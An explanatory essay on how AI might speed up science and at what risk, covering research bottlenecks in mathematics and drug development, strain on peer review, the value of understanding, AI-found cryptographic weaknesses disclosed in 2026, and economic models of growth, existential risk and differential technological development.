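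### Why mathematics moves faster than medicine

When a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits this kind of automatic checking with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. These fields have automated much of the bottleneck that Narayanan and Kapoor compare to a toll booth.

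In biology, checking a prediction usually means doing an experiment. If an AI system predicts what a protein does, somebody has to make the protein and test it in living cells, however good the prediction is, so each further prediction adds another experiment. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can so far automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

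In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a set of tasks that all have to be done. How much AI helps depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how well it does them and how much weakness in one task holds back the rest. Using data on hundreds of fields, Jones concludes that such bottlenecks are strong in almost every field.

For the median field, the result reduces to a simple formula. Let k be the share of today's research budget that pays for work AI cannot improve. Even if AI does everything else instantly and for nothing, research speeds up by at most

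1 / k²

The square appears because AI helps in two ways. Only a fraction k of the work is left, and the whole budget can now go to that fraction.

Machines and materials account for about a third of research spending. If AI made that third infinitely productive while people kept doing everything they do now, k would be two-thirds and research would go 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of the machine work, because microscopes and particle accelerators stayed as they are, research would go 1.44 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to take over about half of what human researchers do, however capable it is. If AI did 90% of their work, the limit would rise to 225 times the current speed.

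This helps explain why mathematics and medicine differ so much. Almost all of a mathematician's work is thinking, so k could become very small. Jones compares this with economics, where a computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for one large statistical analysis, a task that would take a lifetime by hand. Economists' understanding of the economy has not sped up nearly as much.

Anthropic's study, of which Jones is a lead author, estimates how much AI could raise research output in different fields. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing and statistics. It would rise three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If everyone used AI with its present abilities, output would rise by a factor of about 2.0 in statistics and 1.4 in chemistry. These are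 model estimates, not observed gains, as Radar Digital stresses.

### From a hypothesis to an approved drug

Money can relieve some bottlenecks, but not all. If doctors need to know whether patients are still well after two years, doubling the budget won't give them the answer in one. For delays like this, the relevant rule is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it:

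speed-up = total time ÷ (time of the fixed stages + new time of the others)

A new drug usually starts with a hypothesis about a target, often a protein whose activity contributes to a disease. AI can shorten this stage by searching the literature, analysing genetic data and predicting the protein's structure. It can also speed up the design of a compound that acts on the target without harming the rest of the body, although chemists still have to make the promising candidates. Researchers then test these in cells and animals. AI can help plan the experiments and interpret the results, but it can't shorten the time an animal takes to respond.

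Trials in people are the hardest stage to shorten. Software that matches patients to trials may speed up recruitment by reducing the time staff spend reading medical records. After that, doctors have to give the drug and wait. A regulator then reviews the evidence. AI can help prepare the documents and find errors in them, but officials still need time to decide.

The table uses invented but plausible lengths for each stage. In the middle column, AI makes the first two stages ten times faster. In the last column, it does the same for every stage except human trials.

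| Stage | Years today | Faster discovery | Everything faster except trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Designing a compound | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cell and animal tests | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Human trials | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Regulator's review | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **13** | **8.5** | **6.7** |
| **Overall speed-up** | | **1.5 times** | **1.9 times** |

Even if every stage except the trials took no time, the total would be six years, a speed-up of only 2.2 times. If the trials in the last column took four years instead of six, the total would fall to 4.7 years, a speed-up of 2.8 times. For getting cures sooner, how trials work therefore matters at least as much as how clever the AI is.

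AI could still shorten trials indirectly by producing better drugs. Larger effects are easier to detect, so a drug that works twice as well needs roughly a quarter as many patients to show that it works. This saves time on recruitment but not on waiting for patients' outcomes. Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade relies on such gains and on quicker approval.

Better drug candidates would also fail less often. Suppose 100 drugs enter trials each year and 10 succeed. If AI improved the candidates so that 20 succeeded, patients would get twice as many new medicines, even though each one took as long as before. The table doesn't show this benefit because it measures how many years patients wait for a particular cure.

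So far, AlphaFold has had more effect early in the research process than later. Hill and Stein found no evidence that early-stage drug development had turned to the proteins whose structures AlphaFold revealed, although they think it may do so later. Scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and they seem to use AlphaFold's predictions to help with those experiments.

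### Reviewers and students

Every extra manuscript needs a reviewer, and AI produces manuscripts much faster than universities can train competent reviewers. An audit of 2.5 million medical papers, which Castellacci and colleagues cite, found one made-up reference for every 277 papers in the first weeks of 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. The rate is still low, but made-up references are among the easiest errors to catch, so reviewers who miss them are probably missing subtler mistakes too.

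The obvious remedy is for AI to do some of the reviewing, and Narayanan and Kapoor mention projects that already use it to look for flaws in published papers. It should work well for errors in arithmetic or references. It is riskier as a replacement for human judgement, because different models tend to make the same mistakes, so an AI reviewer may miss errors that another model made in writing the paper. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four companies in which the errors in chemistry and physics had correlations above 0.8.

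Authors also have little reason to disclose that they used AI, because readers rate a paper 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that its author had help from AI. Authors disclose AI use in only about 1.5% of medical manuscripts.

The damage to training would take longer to appear. Jeannot fears that if AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will hire fewer students and buy more computing power. Output would rise at first, but eventually too few experts would be left to notice the AI's mistakes.

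Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams, while the difference in established scientists was much smaller. This is some evidence that groups using AI employ fewer junior scientists, but it is weaker than it looks because the figures are per paper. A group that publishes three times as many papers can have fewer juniors on each one without employing fewer in total. Junior scientists who used AI were also more likely than others to go on to lead their own research.

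How students use AI probably matters more than whether they use it. In two experiments by Lehmann and colleagues, described by Castellacci and colleagues, people learned to program with or without a language model. Average results were about the same, but those who asked the model for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. Language models can do the reading, analysis and writing through which doctoral students learn to be scientists. Calculators, which raised similar worries but did not end mathematical reasoning, do only one narrow part of the job.

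### Is human understanding worth anything beyond the results?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) start from the example of an oracle that answers every scientific question correctly but never explains why. They agree that we should use the oracle's vaccines, but they think such a world would have lost something that science exists to provide, because nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or carry on if the oracle disappeared.

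They give three reasons to care about this. Understanding is valuable in itself, as an achievement. It is also useful, because people who know why something works can tell when it is about to fail. Finally, a society that doesn't understand the systems it relies on can't properly argue about them or decide to change course.

The history of astronomy supports the point about usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the Earth-centred model of the universe predicted the planets' movements very well. Whenever a prediction failed, astronomers added another small circle to a planet's path. Putting the Sun at the centre did not give much better predictions at first, but it gave a far simpler explanation. An AI system trained only to predict could have kept adding circles for a long time.

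Understanding takes time, though, and people die while they wait for treatments. Heidari and Mohseni therefore propose separating the use of a result from its explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully knowing how it worked, and they still don't fully know how lithium works. Under the proposal, patients could receive a treatment found by AI as soon as trials confirm it. The scientific record would list it as verified but not yet understood, and explaining it would become a priority for later research.

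This sensible answer removes most of the conflict over treatments that already work. As they concede, it doesn't resolve the conflict over money, because a team that spends five years explaining a successful drug could have spent them looking for another one. If the explanation offered only the satisfaction of understanding, it would be hard to tell a patient with an untreatable disease that it came first.

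Many theorems in pure mathematics have no practical use, so a proof that nobody could follow would give people very little. Much of the value of the Erdős result lies in the link between geometry and algebraic number theory, which mathematicians can now study and use elsewhere.

In medicine, the stronger reason to pay for understanding is that it often leads to more results. Pasteur's germ theory was the basis for the clean-water campaigns, but it also explained why people should wash their hands and sterilise instruments, and it guided later researchers' search for vaccines. AI may one day find all such applications without anyone needing to understand the theory. Until someone shows that it can do so reliably, including in areas where it has never been tested, shifting money from explanation to faster results could leave patients with fewer cures in the long run.

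## Could faster science do more harm than good?

Germ theory helped doctors prevent infections, but twentieth-century weapons programmes also used it to learn how to infect people deliberately. Research whose results can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use research. Taken literally, this definition covers almost all of science, so people usually reserve the term for research that would be easy to misuse or whose misuse would have severe effects.

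The best-known dispute over such work concerns bird flu. In 2011 two teams of virologists testing whether the virus could come to spread between mammals each produced a strain that did. Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, while critics objected that the teams had created a dangerous strain themselves. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and both papers appeared in 2012. *Dangerous Science*, a book that opens with this dispute, recommends that scientists assess risks and benefits broadly while they are still designing an experiment. That is good advice when the danger is visible in the plan, as it was with bird flu.

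### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In a 2019 paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided this mostly by luck, and that they can't un-invent a technology once they have invented it.

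His main example is nuclear weapons. Building one requires uranium or plutonium that few organisations besides governments can produce, but physicists in the early 1930s had no way of knowing that. If anyone had been able to set off a nuclear explosion with some metal, some glass and an electric current, millions of people could have destroyed a city. A few of them would have wanted to, and cities could not have lasted long.

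Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing terrible things or solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary enormously. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

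The more people who can use a dangerous technology, the more likely it is that someone will misuse it, even if people are no more malicious than before. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would use it for mass murder in a given year. If a thousand people have the means, the chance that somebody does so that year is 0.01%. If a million people have the means, the chance is 9.5%, and with a hundred million it is almost certain that somebody will.

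Bostrom doesn't say whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it's false. He thinks a general halt to technology is unrealistic and would mean giving up a great deal, so he looks at policing that could stop anyone in time and at much stronger global governance. He acknowledges that both could do great harm in the wrong hands.

The vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't show that faster science is bad. If there is a technology that would by default destroy the civilization that discovers it, slower research only delays the discovery, unless people use the extra time to prepare or something else removes the danger first.

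### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort that nobody had found a military use for number theory. Since the 1970s, number theory has protected bank payments, private messages and state secrets. The usual method relies on a problem that is easy to set but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but takes far longer to recover them from the product. Cryptographers have no proof that such problems are hard, but trust them because many clever people have tried and failed to solve them quickly.

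Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes how researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a deliberately simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected a system in use, and Anthropic described both openly.

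Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly have been better. The world was already replacing its older algorithms, so AI could test the new ones before everyone depended on them. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems at once.

On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed further discoveries, which did affect some cryptography in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat. But according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" in a separate notice that day. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending*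 (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets.

Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

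Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

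This kind of work looked harmless when it began. Someone reviewing the plan in the spring would have seen a company testing how good its model was at mathematics, and the July results would have given little reason to worry. The December results came from the same kind of test. *Dangerous Science* recommends assessing the plan, but that would have given little warning here, because the danger depended on whether a weakness existed, and nobody knew that until the models found it. For research like this, the important precautions come after there is a result, when somebody has to decide who sees it and whom to warn.

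The companies have a good argument for having looked for these flaws. They did not create them, and the public was protected only as long as nobody else found them. Finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two laboratories found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could well do the same.

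But that also limits what secrecy can achieve, and secrecy creates problems of its own. Outside cryptographers can't examine the flaws, and users can't tell whether they are affected. The Rupture Brief gives the example of bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with signatures based on elliptic curves. The companies did not say whether that kind of mathematics is affected. The article also raises the concern that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two AI companies and the officials they consult.

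So far the episode is closer to a grey ball than a black one, partly because replacements were ready. Cryptographers had spent years developing them in case somebody built a powerful quantum computer. Even so, the companies that found the flaws need months to protect themselves, and organisations with older systems and fewer engineers will probably need longer. Switching also doesn't protect encrypted messages that an adversary has already copied. A comparable surprise in biology would be much worse, because people's immune systems can't be replaced the way encryption can.

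### One more year of science, or a year's delay

A single case can't settle whether faster science is harmful on balance. The most thorough attempt to answer this question is Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Clancy, who worked for the foundation Open Philanthropy on making science more productive, wanted to know whether his field was overlooking the dangers.

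Like Jones and Summers, he imagines a one-year pause in science, which eventually leaves people a year behind in income and health. He then adds a time of perils, a period in which new capabilities make catastrophe more likely than before or after. In his model, this period begins when small groups can use advanced biotechnology to kill on a large scale. The pause delays its start by a year, so people spend one less year in danger.

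Clancy introduces the trade-off with a parable about a parent who cares equally about a child and a future grandchild. The time of perils begins when the child is born and adds a yearly risk of death, d. One more year of science means one more year of this risk. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so two lives are at stake. Writing U for the value of a life, the expected cost is

2 × d × U

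The benefits take so long to arrive that only the grandchild receives them. If higher income improves a life by a proportion x, and better health by a proportion y, the benefit is about

(x + y) × U

Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25% in every later year. On his scale, this makes life about 0.125% better. Global life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. He credits science with 56% of the rise, which makes lives about 0.26% longer per year of science. The two sides are equal when

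d = (0.125% + 0.26%) / 2 ≈ 0.2%

So if the time of perils adds less than 0.2% to everyone's yearly chance of dying, the parent should want science to continue.

The full model covers the whole population and has more detailed timing. In it, discoveries take about 20 years to become useful technologies in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, a total of 74. Clancy assumes the dangers begin after only 15 years, because a pandemic would spread in weeks or months.

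He also assumes a 2% chance each year that AI, nuclear war or something unforeseen transforms the world so much that past trends no longer help predict the effects of science. The chance that today's trends still apply is about 74% after 15 years but only 22% after 74, so the benefits count for much less than the dangers in his model. The benefits still outweigh the dangers if the added risk of death is below about 0.13 to 0.15% a year, depending on how he models health.

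### What the forecasters expected

Clancy estimated the size of the risk using a 2022 forecasting tournament. It brought together specialists, including 14 in biosecurity, and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. The groups exchanged arguments before giving their final estimates. Clancy had to infer yearly risks from answers about 2030, 2050 and 2100, so the figures are rough.

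| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Pausing is better if the future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years | 95 to 472 years |

The experts' estimate of added deaths is 18 times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters expected extra deaths equivalent to Covid-19's 2021 death toll once every 48 years, and the experts expected the same toll once every two and a half years. Both estimates are well below the break-even level, so science would be worth its risks on either forecast if catastrophes killed many people but never ended civilisation.

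The risk of extinction changes the answer, and the experts' estimate of that risk is 143 times the superforecasters'. The last row of the table measures the future in years of present welfare, where one year means the welfare of everyone now alive for a year. In the version Clancy prefers, which models health more realistically, his results imply that a year of science is worth about 11 days (0.03 years) of life for everyone on Earth on the superforecasters' figures. At their 1 in 625,000 risk of losing the entire future, a year of science stops being worthwhile when the future is worth more than 0.03 × 625,000, or about 19,000 years. On the experts' figures, a year of science is worth about eight days, and the limit falls to 95 years.

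For comparison, eight billion people living as we do for another thousand years would be worth 1,000 years of present welfare. That is far above the experts' limit and far below the superforecasters'. If people became ten times richer, each year would be worth a little over two years of present welfare.

Clancy revised these figures after the first version of his report, which put the break-even risk at 0.2 to 0.5% a year. In that version, a pause was better only if the future was worth more than about 400 to 1,000 years on the experts' forecasts, or 66,500 to 178,000 on the superforecasters'. Among other changes, the revised version no longer has the dangers and benefits arriving at the same time. The changes made science look worse on every measure, but Clancy's conclusion stayed the same.

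### Why Clancy still favours speed

Clancy believes faster science is very unlikely to do net harm. He thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. His best evidence comes from a part of the tournament where participants predicted one another's forecasts. Those who did this well, and so presumably understood the opposing arguments, gave much lower estimates of extinction risk. Among the experts, the most accurate fifth put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1%, while the least accurate fifth put it at 32%.

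He also noticed that participants who were pessimistic about AI tended to be pessimistic about unrelated risks. The third most worried about AI thought an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural disaster was 14 times as likely to cause a global catastrophe as the least worried third did. Perhaps people inclined to worry are more likely to become experts on catastrophe. An earlier panel of specialists forecast biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022, which allows a small test of their accuracy. Their middle estimates implied 2.75 attacks, and apparently there was one.

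This is reasonable evidence that the experts lean towards pessimism, but it doesn't show that the superforecasters are right about extinction. They developed their skill by getting regular feedback on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody gets that kind of feedback on a 1 in 625,000 risk.

Even if the experts are right, Clancy adds, it may be too late for a pause to help. He sees a 50% chance that scientists have already published the dangerous discoveries and that only better tools, most likely AI, are needed to make them usable. In that case, stopping basic research would deprive people of its benefits without delaying the danger.

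He gives the same probability to faster science shortening the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Researchers respond quickly to emergencies. Roughly one in twenty scientific papers published after May 2020 concerned Covid-19, a disease that was unknown a year earlier.

Multiplying 25% by 50% and 50% again gives a chance of about 6% that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. Clancy acknowledges that this doesn't settle the matter, because the losses in the 6% of cases might outweigh the gains in the other 94%. He is reluctant to calculate whether they do, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience.

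A 6.25% chance of a 1 in 4,375 yearly risk is equivalent to a yearly risk of 1 in 70,000. In the version of the calculation Clancy prefers, that makes a pause worthwhile if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare, and many people would value it more highly than that. But this ignores the possibility that faster science reduces the risk, which Clancy thinks is equally likely. If the reduction were as large as the increase, the two would cancel. So even if faster science is very unlikely to be harmful, it may not be good on average. That depends heavily on whether science can bring the dangerous period to an end.

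Clancy favours speeding up science and reducing its dangers as two separate projects, much as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. He allows exceptions for unusually dangerous fields, such as experiments that make pathogens more capable.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked for three expert evaluations of the report, including Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of "The Returns to Science"* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of "The Returns to Science"* (2024). The review covered replication of the results, the choice of economic and biological inputs, and the design of the model, and the reviewers suggested further checks and extensions. Clancy replied in detail in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (2024).

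### A good return, but good enough?

Leaving aside the risk of extinction, Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 60 times as much good as giving it to someone who earns $50,000 a year. His first estimate was 220 times. Both figures are below Open Philanthropy's threshold for grants in global health and wellbeing, which was historically about 1,000 on the same scale and has since risen. A funder with opportunities that good should not simply pay for more science of average quality.

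Clancy defends his programme by arguing that a funder can make everyone else's spending more productive. The world spends about $360 billion a year on science, he told 80,000 Hours. If a $1 billion programme made that money 10% more productive, it would be like adding $36 billion of research. At $70 of benefit per dollar, the gain would be $2.5 trillion, a return of more than 2,000 to one. He said he was making up the 10%. A 4% improvement would be enough to reach the 1,000 threshold, but 1% would fall far short.

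### How much should the far future count?

Much of the argument over Clancy's report has been about discounting. Economists often discount future money because people will probably be richer by then, so an extra dollar will matter less to them. This reason doesn't apply to survival, since richer people lose at least as much by dying.

Clancy justifies his 2% discount rate differently. He counts the welfare of future people equally but thinks we know less about how today's choices will affect them the further ahead we look. Critics reply that constant discounting gives absurd results over long periods. At 0.5% a year, welfare 10,000 years from now counts for less than a billion-billionth of welfare today, which implies that people living 10,000 years ago should have accepted a slightly better meal even if it meant none of us would ever exist.

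Defenders answer that those people could not have known which of their choices would affect us. That is true of most choices, but extinction is again the exception, because its effect on later generations is easy to predict.

A constant rate is right if the chance of catastrophe is the same every year and we know what it is. If we don't know, the effective rate should fall over time. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. Averaging the two possibilities gives an effective rate of about 1% a year over the next decade, but only 0.17% over a thousand years, because by then nearly all the remaining value is in the case where the rate was low.

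Whether a pause makes sense depends less on the choice of discount rate here than on the choice of forecaster. Clancy calculates the discount rate at which the value of the future would equal the limits in his preferred version, assuming a constant population and incomes growing by 1% a year. On the superforecasters' figures, a pause makes sense only at a discount rate below about 0.05% a year, which is unusually low. It makes sense at any rate below 1.4% on the experts' figures. US government guidance on cost-benefit analysis has recommended 1.1% for the longest-run effects, so an official using a fairly conventional rate could favour a pause if they accepted the experts' figures.

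Counting only people alive today, as Bostrom does in his paper on timing, removes almost all the value of the far future from this model, and with it the main argument for a pause. But it also removes most of the benefits, because today's research takes 74 years to benefit the average person. Most people now alive would face the danger and die before they benefited, except in rich countries, where new technologies arrive much sooner. On this view, the case for speed holds only if research benefits people within a few decades, as Amodei and Bostrom expect it to with powerful AI.

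### How powerful AI changes the inputs

The forecasters gave their answers between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Clancy's assumed 2% yearly chance of radical change includes 1.6% for AI that transforms the economy, or about a 27% chance by 2043. Anyone who expects powerful AI much sooner would assume a higher yearly chance. If the total were 10% a year, the chance that today's trends still apply would be about 21% when the dangers begin and 0.04% when the benefits arrive. Ordinary science would then look hardly worth doing, since the world would almost certainly change radically before the results reached most people.

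AI could also shorten the wait. If it cut the 74 years to 20, the benefits would arrive soon after the dangers, and a year of science would be worth far more than 11 days of life. How far the wait can shrink depends on the slow stages of research, such as clinical trials, and on how quickly poorer countries get new treatments.

The danger itself might grow. Clancy notes that biological weapons have been hard to make partly because few people have the research skills, and that AI is probably lowering this barrier. In the invented urn example, this moves the world from a thousand capable people towards a million. Lowering the barrier also makes his "too late" scenario more likely, because AI could help people use knowledge that scientists published long ago. Pausing biology would then achieve little, and safety would depend more on what AI systems will help with. His risk figures cover only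 biological threats, not risks from AI systems themselves.

Clancy's model considers one extra year of average science. Powerful AI might instead deliver decades of progress within a few years, and it would not speed up every field equally. Computers can do most of the work of finding a mathematical weakness, but every bank, hospital and government office has to replace its own vulnerable software. Something similar could happen in biology if AI greatly speeds up design, which attackers and defenders both need, but not clinical trials, which only defenders need.

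## Is it better to speed up some sciences and not others?

If AI speeds up pathogen design more than vaccine testing, the order in which technologies arrive may matter as much as the overall pace. However, economists have usually assumed that speeding up all sciences equally is good, and if they are right, there is less reason to choose between them.

### Skipping a year

The philosopher Toby Ord questions this assumption in the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). He imagines a burst of progress that leaves science, the economy, institutions and morals all one year ahead of where they would have been. If life keeps improving, every later year is better than it would have been, but calling this a lasting gain assumes that the future is endless. If humanity will end one day, the value of the burst depends on whether the end comes on a fixed date or progress brings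 it forward too.

Suppose humanity has ten years left, and quality of life rises by one point a year from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. If people skip the first year and start at 2, the effect depends on what causes the end. If the end date is fixed, for example because the sun burns out, they live through years worth 2 to 11, a total of 65. If the end comes from an invention that kills everyone soon after somebody makes it, the end also comes a year sooner, and they live through years worth 2 to 10, a total of 54. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

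Ord turns this into a general rule in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If humanity's end date is fixed, skipping ahead a year is worth roughly the quality of the final year minus the quality of the present one. If the end also comes a year sooner, people lose the present year and gain nothing. The length of the future makes no difference in either case.

Nobody knows which kind of ending to expect, so let p be the probability that the date is fixed. Skipping a year is then worthwhile on average if

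p × (quality of the extra year at the end) > quality of the year skipped

In the example, the extra year is worth 11 and the skipped year is worth 1, so p needs to be only about 9%. Anyone who expects the distant future to be far better than the present can therefore favour speed even if they think humanity will probably destroy itself.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* defends a similar bet. It argues that if a civilisation lasts until something beyond its control ends it, it has probably spread widely and governed itself well, so most of the value lies in such futures. The essay also explains that the bet could fail if, for instance, self-destruction were 15 times as likely as a fixed end but the fixed-end futures were only ten times as valuable. By Ord's rule, at odds of 15 to 1, the final year must be more than 16 times as good as this one. That is easy to believe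 if people settle other planets, and harder if quality of life levels off.

The fixed-date endings are mostly natural, and they are rare. One estimate from the fossil and geological record puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 870,000 a year. If humanity ends in the next few centuries, people will almost certainly have caused it. Ord, who describes himself as an advocate of progress, thinks its advocates have left a gap in their argument, and he would like somebody to fill it. He doesn't conclude that progress is bad or that stagnation would be better.

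### Getting through the danger faster

The most developed attempt to do so is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner. They study how the speed of technological growth affects the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, and find that faster growth usually lowers that chance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner disagree with Ord's gloomier case mainly because they assume a different relationship between technology and danger. In Ord's case, catastrophe comes at a certain point in technological progress, so faster progress brings it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk, which depends on how long people live with a given level of technology. Suppose the nuclear standoff has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year until some later advance makes it safe. If the advance takes 100 years, the total chance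 of catastrophe is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast, so that the advance takes 50 years, the chance is 4.9%.

Under transition risk, by contrast, the danger comes from developing something new. Suppose scientists will eventually run 100 experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. The total risk is again 9.5%, whether they take a century or a decade. But if laboratories skip precautions to go faster, each experiment becomes more dangerous and the total risk rises. It would be safest not to run the experiments at all.

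Stopping progress doesn't protect against state risk, the danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition, because even a small yearly chance of catastrophe adds up to near certainty if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk would probably be lower at first, but people would have to live through the past century's arms races and industrialisation again.

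State risk alone gives no reason to expect that technology will ever become safe, so the paper adds an argument about wealth. In its main example, doubling the level of technology doubles the yearly risk if nothing else changes, while giving up half of potential consumption for safety cuts the risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A society that doubles its technology and spends the whole gain on safety therefore halves its risk and keeps its standard of living.

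Poor societies have more urgent uses for money than safety. As people get richer, additional purchases matter less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more for safety. The yearly existential risk rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that some economists see in pollution.

The curve falls far enough only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. Economists measure how quickly with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption benefits them equally whether they are rich or poor, and when γ is higher, the rich benefit less. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which fits the estimates they cite.

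Their simulation starts in 1949 and puts the risk today at about 0.1% a year. The risk peaks around 2049, and the chance of surviving the whole period from now on is 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it would remove the risk of the next ten years. Making those years perfectly safe would help just as much, and halving the yearly risk for the next twenty years would help slightly more. So even in a model that favours speed, a modest success in reducing risk directly is worth as much as a decade of progress in all technology.

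The simulation also assumes that governments choose the best policy. A commenter in a 2019 online discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear losing to one another, and that this fear persists when they become rich. The objection is serious, since the United States was already one of the richest countries in the world when it built up its nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can reverse their result. In one case they construct, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster technology doesn't affect, and a large enough acceleration reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

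In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, quotes a passage explaining that if faster experimentation raises risk disproportionately, there can be a point beyond which faster growth is less safe. The blog still tells executives that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk, which goes further than the research does. We can't infer from a safest rate above zero that today's rate is too slow, let alone that the rate powerful AI might bring would be safe. The 2024 version also says explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies.

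### Changing the order

Ord, Trammell and Aschenbrenner all discuss speeding everything up equally, and none of them thinks this is the only option. Ord notes that if advancing all progress turned out to be harmful while advancing parts of it did good, the remaining parts would have to be worse than average. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a lot. Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in ten years and a complete defence against it in fifteen, with a 1% chance of catastrophe each year in between.

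| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Everything comes two years earlier | Year 8 | Year 13 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Only the danger comes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Only the defence comes twice as fast | Year 10 | Year 7.5 | 0 | 0% |

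Doubling the speed of everything halves the risk, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner would expect. Speeding up only the defence removes the risk, and speeding up only the danger almost doubles it. AI could create the situation in the fourth row without anybody intending it, if it speeds up design but not clinical trials.

Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development. Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper on existential risk, and *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reproduces and discusses the passage. Bostrom thought someone would always get around bans on profitable technologies, and that with some technologies a single violation could be fatal. But he believed people could influence how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs,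 protective gear and diagnostic tools to arrive as early as possible, and biological weapons as late as possible.

Later writers made the idea less dependent on sorting technologies into good and bad. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, start from a specific risk and ask which changes in timing would reduce it. They distinguish three kinds of helpful technology:

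- Defensive technologies protect people from a danger, as a vaccine does.
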